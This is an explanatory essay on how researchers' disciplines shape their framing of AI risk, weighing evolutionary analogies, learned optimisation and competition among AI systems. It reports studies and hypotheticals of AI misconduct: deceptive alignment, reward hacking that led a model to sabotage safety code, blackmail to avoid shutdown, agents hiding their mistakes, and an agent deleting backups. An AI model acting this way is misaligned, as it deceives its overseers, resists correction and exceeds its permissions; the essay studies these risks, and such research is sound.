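# How Researchers' Home Disciplines Shape the Way They Frame AI Risk

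## What it means for a discipline to frame AI risk

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, including accidents, deliberate misuse, the loss of human control and, in the extreme case, human extinction. People from many fields now study it. Long before modern AI existed, evolutionary biologists, ecologists, economists, computer security researchers and scholars of science and technology studies (who examine how scientists, engineers and organisations produce knowledge and machines) had their own models of how things go wrong. They also differ in what they accept as proof.

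Disciplines differ in how they explain why an AI agent might do harm. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools, such as a web browser or a company's file system. Suppose a firm asks an agent to cut the cost of running its customer database, and the agent deletes the backup copies. Five specialists might explain this as follows.

- An evolutionary biologist: the process that produced the agent kept whatever behaviour scored well, unwanted shortcuts included, so its developer should change what that process rewards.
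- An ecologist: thousands of copies of this agent are settling into systems that have no defences against them, so somebody should slow their spread and keep them varied.
- An economist: the firm rewarded low costs and could neither write down nor watch everything else it cared about, so it needs better incentives, better monitoring and a rule about who pays for the damage.
- A computer security researcher: the agent had permission to delete backups, and it hardly matters whether it blundered or an intruder was steering it, so the firm should take the permission away.
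- A scholar of science and technology studies: managers under pressure to save money gave an agent control of the database and gave nobody the job of checking it, so the firm should reorganise the work.

These are caricatures, and real members of each field disagree among themselves. Still, different diagnoses lead to different remedies, and the last answer also changes what counts as the "system". *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) recounts that Johnson and Verdicchio proposed counting the human actors as part of an AI system. They also warned that people debating AI risk can confuse machine autonomy with the human autonomy that drives the harm.

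Some of the answers are compatible. The biologist explains where a tendency came from, the security researcher explains why a system with that tendency could reach the backups, and a firm could act on both explanations. The answers conflict when money is short, or when somebody claims that one remedy makes the others unnecessary.

### Training, misalignment and the range of harms

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with adjustable connections between them. Training automatically adjusts a model's internal numbers, mainly the strengths of those connections, so that its outputs score better on a chosen measure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other material through the model, which takes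 weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model, often by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that an automatic check finds correct. Developers then connect the model to tools, which lets it work as an agent. People choose the data, the measure and the procedure, but nobody programs the resulting behaviour line by line.

That gap leaves room for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The measure may be a poor stand-in for the goal, as "low running costs" is for "a database that runs cheaply and still works". Or the measure may be fine on the training examples, but the system learns a goal that departs from the intended one in new situations. Harm can also occur without misalignment, as when an agent does what its user intended by helping a fraudster write convincing emails.

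Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are harms that come from changes in how people and institutions behave. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer list of 24 kinds of risk, including false information, environmental harm, unemployment and AI-assisted weapons. The 272 experts surveyed gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are now.

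"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage on a civilisational scale to something intangible such as democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues warn that these thresholds may not be equivalent. A loss of $100 billion and the extinction of humanity would both count as catastrophic, so two experts can give the same probability of catastrophe and have quite different futures in mind.

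### What a frame is

A frame is a model or analogy that determines what counts as the danger, its causes and ways to reduce it. In the study of communication, *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives frames four functions: defining a problem, diagnosing its causes, making a moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. A particular frame need not perform all four. The definition used here leaves out moral judgement because values cannot be investigated in the same ways as causes.

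Entman put as much weight on what a frame omits as on what it includes. His main example is an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options described lives saved, 72% of subjects chose the programme that would certainly save 200. When the options described deaths, only 22% chose the same programme, now worded as 400 people certain to die. Both wordings describe the same facts, so no observation could favour one over the other. Frames for AI risk differ because they attribute the harm to different causes, and evidence can bear on causes.

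A metaphor becomes a frame when somebody commits to the cause and remedy it suggests, and it can then be wrong. LawAI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 comparisons for AI, including an evolutionary process, a complex adaptive system and a vulnerable attack surface, and argues that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. Metaphors still influence people, within limits. In a 2011 study that LawAI describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order measures more than people who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups favoured them.

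A formal model is different again. Take the theory of deterrence, which Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, trace to the economist Gary Becker. If *p* is the probability of detection, *F* the cost of the penalty and *b* the expected benefit of the crime, the penalty deters when

*p* × *F* > *b*.

The inequality is only arithmetic until someone decides what its letters stand for. Proposing to prevent harm by threatening AI agents with shutdown adds the claim that an agent weighs a threatened shutdown the way an offender weighs a prison term. Adding that claim makes the model a frame. The same claim is much more plausible for a company facing a fine. Neither the arithmetic nor the claim settles whether deterrence should be the aim. Ash and colleagues note that before Becker, theorists of sentencing argued from retribution or rehabilitation. Choosing between deterrence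 and these other aims is a value judgement.

Public disputes over AI come down to values less than one might expect. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and to classify each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved. On existential risk, 40.1% of root disagreements concerned causal claims, 25.7% forecasts and 11.1% values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether failures will be recoverable.

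Arguments about AI companions can be about values rather than facts. Andrew Huberman questions whether comfort from an artificial partner is the good that people were after, though he does not contest the reductions in loneliness that Eugenia Kuyda reports among people who talk to chatbots. The 11.1% is probably a rough figure, because the corpus consists of what guests on one podcast chose to say, and language models had to infer the 42.5% of value premises that the guests left unstated. But it does suggest that much of the argument over existential risk is open to evidence.

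### Whose frame it is

It is easy to confuse the field an argument's frame comes from with the field its author trained in, or either of these with the author's employer or social circle. A researcher's home discipline is the field they trained in, even if they later adopt frames from other fields.

People can use the reasoning of a discipline in which they neither trained nor work, as the federal judges studied by Ash and colleagues did. The judges had trained in law and worked for the courts. Between 1976 and 1998, almost half of the federal bench attended a two-week economics course, funded largely by business and conservative foundations. Afterwards, the attendees used more economic language in their opinions. A reader would need to see both the judges' degrees and their opinions to recognize that they were lawyers using economic reasoning.

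Entman pointed out a danger in borrowing ideas between fields that exchange little: a hypothesis thoroughly discredited in one can become widely accepted in another. For example, an engineer who compares AI with evolution may be using a version of evolutionary theory that biologists abandoned decades ago. The comparison should then be criticized on biological grounds, regardless of the engineer's degree.

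Researchers' employers also affect how they see risk, separately from their disciplines. Toxicologists share a training, yet surveys found that those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. An economist at an AI company who gives a low probability of disaster could have been influenced by economics, the company or friends.

AI safety has become a discipline in its own right, which complicates matters further. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count any recognisably cohesive community of researchers studying one subject as a discipline. A discipline's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and whom the public treats as expert. Within such a community, people with quite different degrees can develop shared practices for producing and accepting knowledge (an epistemic culture). Expertise in AI does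 not guarantee a common frame either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 111 AI experts clustered into two camps, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

### Why a discipline and a view of risk might go together

If researchers in one field worry more about AI risk than researchers in another, the difference could have several causes. Jussila Hammes (2013), in *Civil servants' education and the representativeness of the bureaucracy in environmental policy-making*, found a similar difference among Swedish officials. Those with an economics education chose cheaper environmental policies, on average, than the biologists and social scientists did, though still costlier ones than strict cost-efficiency required. Studying economics may have changed how the officials judge, or people who value the environment less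 may have chosen to study economics. The officials' agencies may have rewarded thrift, or the economists may have been attending to a different harm, such as wasted public money. The same four explanations could apply to any link between researchers' discipline and their views on AI risk, and more than one can be true at once.

Showing that training changes judgement requires following the same people before and after a course and comparing them with others who did not take it, as Ash and colleagues did with the judges. After the course, attendees also ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences. Places went to whoever applied first and the course usually had more applicants than seats, which limits the room for selection, although Ash and colleagues could not completely rule out that judges timed their attendance. The result is still good evidence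 that two weeks of teaching can change professional decisions. It is weaker evidence that economic ideas alone caused the change, because the conservative instructors taught with more emphasis than the liberal ones, and the judges absorbed politics along with the economic models.

If selection causes a gap between disciplines, the gap already exists on the first day of study. Economists have argued for decades about whether their subject makes students selfish or attracts selfish students. Frey and Meier (2003) attributed the greater selfishness of business students to self-selection. They also found that economics students became somewhat less willing to contribute money during their studies, but that medical and veterinary students' willingness fell more. Without that comparison, the decline among economics students would have looked like an effect of studying economics.

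A lottery is the cleanest way to separate the effect of studying a discipline from the kind of student it attracts, and Swedish universities use one to choose between applicants tied at the admission cutoff. *The Cascade Identity* (Bengtsson and Engström, 2026) used tax registers to compare later charitable giving within 11,604 groups of tied applicants. Winning a place in business, a category that includes economics, had no detectable effect on giving compared with whatever the applicant would have done instead. *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?* (Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that more than 900 business and economics students became less prosocial over time than a comparison group. The lottery study deals better with selection, because the students in the other study had chosen their own programme. However, its results apply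 only to applicants at the margin of admission, and charitable giving is a narrow measure of values. Neither study examined judgements of risk, so their designs are more useful than their results for research on how disciplines frame AI risk.

If institutions reward certain conclusions, views should differ between people with the same training but different employers, and should shift when someone changes jobs. A gap between what the same people say anonymously and under their own names would also point to outside pressure. Saeri and colleagues collected their experts' ratings anonymously, partly because some panellists might hold positions in organisations with a stake in AI.

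The remaining possibility is that fields study different harms and each is roughly right about its own. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe such a divide between researchers who work on social harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, and researchers who work on catastrophic ones. One way to test this is to ask everyone about the same harm, with the same threshold and date, and see whether the gap shrinks. Any gap that remains can still be hard to explain. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that AI governance researchers rated risk scenarios as more imminent than technical or sociotechnical researchers did, and links this to their habit of anticipating risks early. That habit might come from training, but people who already worry about the near future may also be more likely to go into governance.

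### Three questions for every frame

Where a frame came from does not decide whether it is any good. For that, three questions apply to all five disciplines.

One test of a discipline's framing of AI risk is whether the mechanism it assumes exists in present AI systems. Koçak and colleagues found six chains of reasoning which held that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people because it is designed rather than evolved. The premise that AI is designed is only partly true. Developers design the training procedure, but as Bengio and colleagues explain, the features inside the model emerge from automatic optimisation rather than hand-coding. Finding out whether training also produces anything like a drive requires examining the systems themselves.

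One test of a frame is whether it predicts something that a rival frame does not. The biologist and the economist would both expect an agent to exploit a badly chosen measure, so the deleted backups favour neither of them. They differ on how the agent would react to a penalty. If the agent responds to incentives, as the economist assumes, announcing a penalty should change its conduct at once. If training has fixed its conduct, as the biologist assumes, the announcement should do little and retraining should do more. The scholar of science and technology studies would expect the same agent to cause more damage in firms that have cut their checking staff, and testing that prediction requires data on firms.

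Laboratory tests, simulations and accidents at real companies can all provide evidence about a frame, but they do not count equally. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell test settings from real use, which weakens the evidence from good behaviour in a test. An empirical check also requires an observation that could have contradicted the frame. Any of the five specialists can explain the missing backups afterwards, but an explanation that would have fitted every outcome does not pass such a check. An ecologist makes a testable claim by forecasting in advance that, under specified conditions, copies of one agent will fail at many firms in the same week.

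## Evolutionary biology: training compared with natural selection

People who expect advanced AI to turn out badly often cite the human species as a precedent. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more copies of their genes.
2. Humans came to want other things, such as sweet food and sex, which once went together with having descendants. Now they often do not, because people can buy sweets that harm their health and can have sex with contraception.
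3. Training an AI model resembles natural selection, because both keep whatever performs well and neither specifies what should go on inside.
4. A trained AI may therefore come to want things that its training did not target.

The claims about humans are fairly safe. The argument depends only on the fact that selection for reproduction produced creatures who care about many other things, so it does not require natural selection to have a target. A biologist could object that it has none, because fitness only describes which genes spread and changes with the environment, whereas developers write down the measure they train a model on.

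Most of the dispute is about whether training is enough like natural selection for the human case to be informative. The conclusion is also weak, because "may" leaves open how likely the unwanted desires are and how much damage they would do. Anyone who uses the argument to forecast catastrophe therefore needs further premises.

### From learned optimisation to extinction

The argument borrows from biology, but its main advocates work in AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) developed it carefully by examining what happens when training produces a model that is itself an optimiser. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in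 a bottle without searching for anything, but the person who designed it was one. Training is also an optimiser, because it searches through possible settings of a model's internal numbers.

If the resulting model also searches, there are two objectives. Call the one that training uses to score the model *B*, and the one that the model uses to choose its actions *M*. With *θ* for the model's internal numbers, *π* for its behaviour and E for an average over training situations, the relationship is

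chosen *θ* = the *θ* that maximises E[*B*(*π*)], where *π* = the behaviour that maximises E[*M*(*π* | *θ*)].

Training scores a model only on its behaviour. Two models with different objectives therefore get the same score if they behave the same way in training. Hubinger and colleagues called the task of making the model's objective (*M*) match the training objective (*B*) the inner alignment problem. They distinguished it from the problem of choosing a *B* that captures what people want.

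A model need not have an *M* at all, and a toy calculation suggests when it would. Suppose a model must cope with *N* situations that each require different behaviour, and training has *P* units of search to spend. It can use *f*(*x*) of them to build a model that does *x* units of searching for itself, and spread the rest over the *N* situations. Each situation then benefits from

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

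As *N* grows, the first term shrinks, so building a model that searches becomes more advantageous. This would explain why plants rely on fixed responses while animals with nervous systems can plan. It also suggests that a general-purpose AI is more likely than a narrow one to have its own aims.

Training might produce the wrong aims because the right ones may take a lot of reasoning to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Being born disliking pain requires much less reasoning. Training data can also fit several aims equally well. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for a door or for something red, because its training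 didn't distinguish between the two aims.

The red-door case supports the same conclusion as the example of human evolution, but doesn't rely on biology. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues called evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they did not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put far more weight on the comparison with natural selection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had supported the 2019 paper. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that a squirrel could hoard nuts as part of a plan if it understood winter and wanted descendants. But its ancestors had to survive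 winter long before they could have brains capable of such planning, so selection produced an urge to hide nuts instead. Yudkowsky and Soares think training likewise produces whatever internal mechanism most easily improves the score.

Their main present-day example is flattery. Training often rewarded models for flattering users, and the models seem to have acquired something like an urge to do it, even with a user at risk of psychosis. This urge may look harmless until the system has more options. Soares made the same point about people on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but the small gap between taste and nutrition became a big one when people could make Oreos. A superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would find its own equivalent of Oreos, and human extinction would be a side effect.

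However, flattery is weak evidence for the comparison with evolution, because any learner that repeats what it was rewarded for will flatter if raters like flattery. The comparison leads to a stronger prediction, that an AI with a real drive for approval would seek forms of approval it had never encountered in training, even while understanding that its developers wanted something else. Models that flatter people in conversation have not yet done this.

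The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, gives the usual reason for citing evolution: human evolution is our only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. Because humans exist, unlike the imaginary agent in the maze with red doors, they are good evidence that such a mismatch can happen. But one case is poor evidence of how often it does.

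### Where the comparison breaks down

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of AI doom at about 5%, thinks analogies to evolution provide roughly no evidence about how hard it is to align AI. He mainly objects that they match up the wrong parts. He divides learning into three levels.

| Level | In humans | In AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
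| Stores what the learner has picked up | Connections between neurons | The model's internal numbers |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activity inside the network |

Natural selection shaped how human brains learn and which experiences they find rewarding, but it did so through the genome, which does not pass on what parents learned. Training, by contrast, directly changes the internal numbers that store a model's knowledge and habits.

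Pope argues that a modern child learns to love ice cream from scratch, by eating it, finding it rewarding and wanting more. This makes the child a poor example of a trained system behaving oddly in new surroundings. The better comparison, in Pope's view, is with two copies of a model trained on different data, whose behavior should differ more than a single trained model's behavior changes when given unfamiliar inputs. Pope draws a mundane lesson for developers, which is to avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions.

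Defenders of the analogy replied that this restates the problem. To never reward bad actions, a developer needs a reward that is right in every case, including cases nobody has thought of. Among the foods our ancestors ate, a taste for nutritious food and a taste for anything sweet and fatty led to the same choices, so selection could not favor one over the other. Pope accepts that getting rewards right is hard, since developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward. The reply succeeds, but it relies on the ambiguity of training data, as the red-door argument does.

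Defenders also dispute how he matches the parts of the analogy. A model goes through a long period of training and, once deployed, adapts briefly to a particular conversation or task. Training could correspond to evolutionary history and the conversation to a lifetime. This fits only loosely, because training also gives the model detailed knowledge of the world, which genes do not pass on. Hubinger and colleagues noted a related difference in 2019. Evolution has to specify a brain through the limited information in DNA, while training sets each of a network's internal numbers individually.

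A more damaging difference is in what the learner can understand, and when. Early humans could not have wanted to maximise their genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Pope makes this point, as does Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who reviewed the book's argument shortly before joining Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Yudkowsky and Soares explain both the squirrel's urge and the human sweet tooth by saying that the animals had to eat before they could understand nutrition. In language models this order is largely reversed, because they learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" from enormous amounts of human writing before they receive most of their rewards.

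Carlsmith grants that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. A model that has the concept "what helps this person" also has the concept "what this person will approve of", and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the training data do not clearly separate the two. So when a model learns human concepts early, it is easier for training to produce good aims, but this does not guarantee them.

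Developers can also test a model in strange situations and retrain it, whereas natural selection could not act against a weakness for ice cream because none existed in the ancestral environment. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested animal breeding as a better comparison. He thinks it plausible that if the smartest of the friendly people carefully and continuously bred humans for friendliness, the process would fail only at a level far beyond present human abilities. Breeding is also part of evolutionary biology, so a biological comparison can support a much more hopeful conclusion.

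But breeders can select only for traits they can observe. Hubinger and colleagues describe a possible case, deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong aims understands that training would change it and behaves well until that is no longer true, so correction would reward the deception. Developers also might not be able to retrain a system that had become more capable than they are. Christiano's comparison is reassuring about systems that people can inspect and change, but much less so about any that have escaped their control.

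Pope sees learning within a human lifetime as the closest parallel to training. Brains and language models both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, with a smaller amount of reward to steer them. He uses this comparison to question whether training a system to do something makes it want to do that thing. Human brains constantly predict what their eyes are about to see, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make the predictions easier. Pope later admitted that he had overstated this a little, since people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings. In an older reply to this kind of argument, Yudkowsky says that upbringing shapes children's values because children already have the machinery to respond to it. An AI might lack that machinery, so raising it like a child might not work.

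Carlsmith disputes a later step in the argument, from strange motives to disaster. He agrees that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme power would produce a world people would find worthless. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, and that such refusals can be reliable without being human-like. Image classifiers, for instance, make mistakes no person would make, and many are still reliable enough to use. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to reject chances to seize power.

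### How trained behaviour carries over

Much of this dispute is about whether behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another, and researchers can test that. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else changes when a model learns to cheat. They gave a model information about how to trick the automatic checks on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme where those tricks worked.

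The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious people and hiding its aims. When the researchers had it work on the code of a safety project, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time. After safety training on ordinary chats, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

This supports the general claim that training can instil tendencies its designers did not target, but evolution is a poor guide to which tendencies will emerge. By analogy with the squirrel, we would expect a model to acquire an urge to make tests pass, and there is no obvious reason for that urge to include sabotaging safety research.

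A variation in the experiment is even harder to explain by selection alone. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of its wider misbehaviour disappeared. Training had rewarded the same conduct in both cases, but the context differed, and so perhaps did what cheating implied about the kind of system the model was. Natural selection has nothing comparable, because animals cannot be told why they behave as they do.

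*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite problem of how to make good behaviour spread. Its test came from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which placed models in fictional situations that left them no ethical way to reach their goals. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the results from this scenario and two others, in which a model could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

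The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test, but the rate fell only to 15%. Using examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. They then tried conversations much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text) instead of 85 million. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

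The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases resembling the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations very different from those it was trained on, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the broader methods.

The result of training on near-copies of the test fits the evolutionary argument quite well, because good scores in familiar situations did not show that the model had acquired the intended values. A statistician would have expected this too, since seeing only one kind of case gives a learner little basis for generalizing to others. The result of training on examples of giving advice fits the argument less well. If training worked as blindly as selection does, examples of resisting temptation should have taught a model to resist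 it better than examples of giving advice did.

Kutasov and colleagues' explanation is that the earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, so a model acting as an agent in a dramatic situation fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. When they trained a model on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about AIs behaving well, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. The persona selection model, a similar theory that Anthropic published in 2026, holds that a model learns to play many characters from human text and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them. Both explanations rely on learning from text, which plays no part in how animals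 evolve instincts.

These experiments are limited because they used older models from one company, and models sometimes recognise a test. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests but had realised when it was being tested. The models that Kutasov and colleagues retrained had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it, but they might still have recognised it as artificial.

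Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging overall picture of Anthropic's progress in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment is compatible with this, since it showed only that one method carried over better than the obvious one. Lindsey's report counts against Pope's optimism more than against his account of the mechanism. If developers have to reward the right behaviour separately in each kind of situation, they will miss some situations.

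Still, the evolutionary argument predicts something more specific than poor generalisation. A model whose good behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar settings might become erratic, imitate a villain from fiction, or pursue some aim of its own with great skill, and only the last resembles humans inventing contraception. When Carlsmith reviewed the evidence in 2025, he found AIs that deceived people and resisted shutdown, but mostly for reasons that people could easily recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal. He also complained that pessimists count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

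Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper, was working at Anthropic when he wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

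## Evolutionary biology: natural selection among AI systems

Natural selection might also act among finished AI systems, because people keep, copy and build on some of them more than others. If it does, one company could train its models perfectly and the outcome could still be bad, since worse-behaved models from elsewhere might spread faster.

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection.

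- Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
- Heredity: later individuals tend to resemble the earlier ones they came from.
- Differences in copying: some variants leave more copies than others.

None of the three conditions requires genes or living things, and AI systems already meet them all, at least loosely. Companies offer models that differ in ability and behavior, and customers adapt them further. Developers reuse code, data and training methods from one model to the next. Successful models gain users, successors and imitators.

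Web browsers also meet the conditions for natural selection. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer fell out of use, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome. This does not imply that browsers will act against their users, because the conditions show only that some kind of selection is happening, not which traits it favours.

### Why competition might favour selfish AI

The browser example comes from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), the best-known argument that selection will favour dangerous traits. Hendrycks, an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety and not a biologist, expects companies and armed forces to hand more and more decisions to whichever AI agents get results. At first people will check the agents' work carefully. After months without trouble they will check less, because checking is slow and their rivals have stopped. Hendrycks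 argues that competition will then shape AI agents more than their designers' intentions do, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.

Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first agent's options plus some illegal ones. It may seldom use them, but it does better when breaking the law is profitable, so its owner grows and other firms copy the agent. Similarly, if one agent is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance, the second is more likely to survive, whether or not it has anything like a wish to.

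Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He says an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless is often selfish by this definition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. Selfish AI is close to certain under such a wide definition, but it need not be very dangerous. To forecast catastrophe, one must argue that AIs will deceive people, seek power or resist correction, and that argument has to rest on examples like the two firms.

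Cooperation also evolves, usually because it helps relatives or because favours are returned. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people. An AI that helped similar AIs would be spreading information like its own, as a worker bee does when it dies defending the hive, but it would have no such reason to help people. AIs that outperformed people at everything would also have little to gain from trading favours with them.

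Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Hendrycks expects many AIs to push people aside gradually. He thinks an AI obsessed with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, would do badly against rivals without the obsession. He treats the risk as a matter of degree, since weaker competition means weaker selection. He therefore recommends international cooperation as well as safety research, and advises against giving AIs rights for several decades.

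Hendrycks's historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand as it has become more capable. People could inspect the rules that the chess program Deep Blue followed in 1997. Later systems taught themselves, performed better and were much more opaque. This shows developers giving up a safety property to get better performance. It is weaker evidence that AIs will become deceptive or power-hungry, because opacity is a drawback that developers tolerate, whereas Hendrycks's argument depends on bad conduct being an advantage.

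### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions of natural selection. He uses the broad definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, but his conclusion about selfishness follows only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. They point to dog breeding, which also meets Lewontin's three conditions but has produced many meek and obedient animals, partly because dogs that attacked people often did not live to breed.

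Boudry and Friederich borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the typical Darwinian case, parents pass small random changes to their offspring, and the environment selects among those changes. AI developers, by contrast, often make large, deliberate changes, take ideas from rival companies as well as from their own earlier models, and decide which versions to release. Boudry and Friederich consider this control over release the most important difference, because even random variation will produce tame animals if a breeder chooses which ones reproduce.

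Some researchers follow biologists in treating control of reproduction as the mark of domestication. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and withdraw. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since its safety depends on what the breeders want. An army could breed AI for lethality, much as people have bred dogs to fight.

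Nobody is in charge of a market, so each company may want safe products and still cut corners to keep up. Boudry and Friederich answer this objection by noting that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish accidents. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI can fail in more ways than an aircraft and that its developers understand it less well than engineers understand aircraft, but they point out that farmers bred crops for millennia without knowing any genetics.

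The airline example shows that competition can favour safety, but this depends on passengers hearing about crashes and wanting to avoid them. A firm whose agent quietly breaks the law on its behalf may never find out, and may not object if it does. Hendrycks's argument is strongest for harms like this, which buyers cannot see or do not suffer from.

### Copying and correction in the Price equation

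Hendrycks appeals to an equation that George Price published in 1970, which applies to any population whose members leave copies. It is useful here because it separates the effect of copying from the effect of correction. Give each AI system a score *z*, which is 1 if it has some trait and 0 if it does not. Let *w* be the number of copies it leaves, and let Δ*z* be the average difference in score between those copies and the original. With a bar for an average over the population, and E likewise for an average, the change in the share of systems with the trait is

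Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

The covariance in the first term is positive if systems with the trait leave more copies than systems without it. The second term is zero if every copy has the same trait as its original, and negative if some copies lose it.

In an invented example, half of all AI agents tend to hide their mistakes. These agents look more competent, so each leaves 1.2 copies on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. The overall average is 1.1 copies. The covariance between hiding mistakes and number of copies is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, and dividing by 1.1 gives about 0.045, so the share of agents that hide mistakes rises from 50% to 54.5%. After ten such rounds, it would be about 86%.

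Now suppose that in each round developers find one in ten of the new copies with the tendency and train it out of them. The second term becomes −(0.5 × 1.2 × 0.1) / 1.1, or about −0.055. This outweighs the copying advantage, so the share falls to 49.1%.

Retraining a few of the agents that hide mistakes therefore reverses the trend, but it does not eliminate the trait. As fewer agents hide mistakes, those that do gain a larger advantage over the average agent. If developers retrain one in ten of them each round, their share falls only to 40% and stays there. To eliminate the trait by retraining alone, developers would have to retrain more than one in six each round. They could also copy these agents less often.

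| What developers do in each round | Share after one round | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.5% | Approaches 100% |
| Retrain one carrier in ten | 49.1% | 40% |
| Retrain one carrier in five | 43.6% | Approaches zero |
| Limit carriers to 0.9 copies each, with no retraining | 47.4% | Approaches zero |

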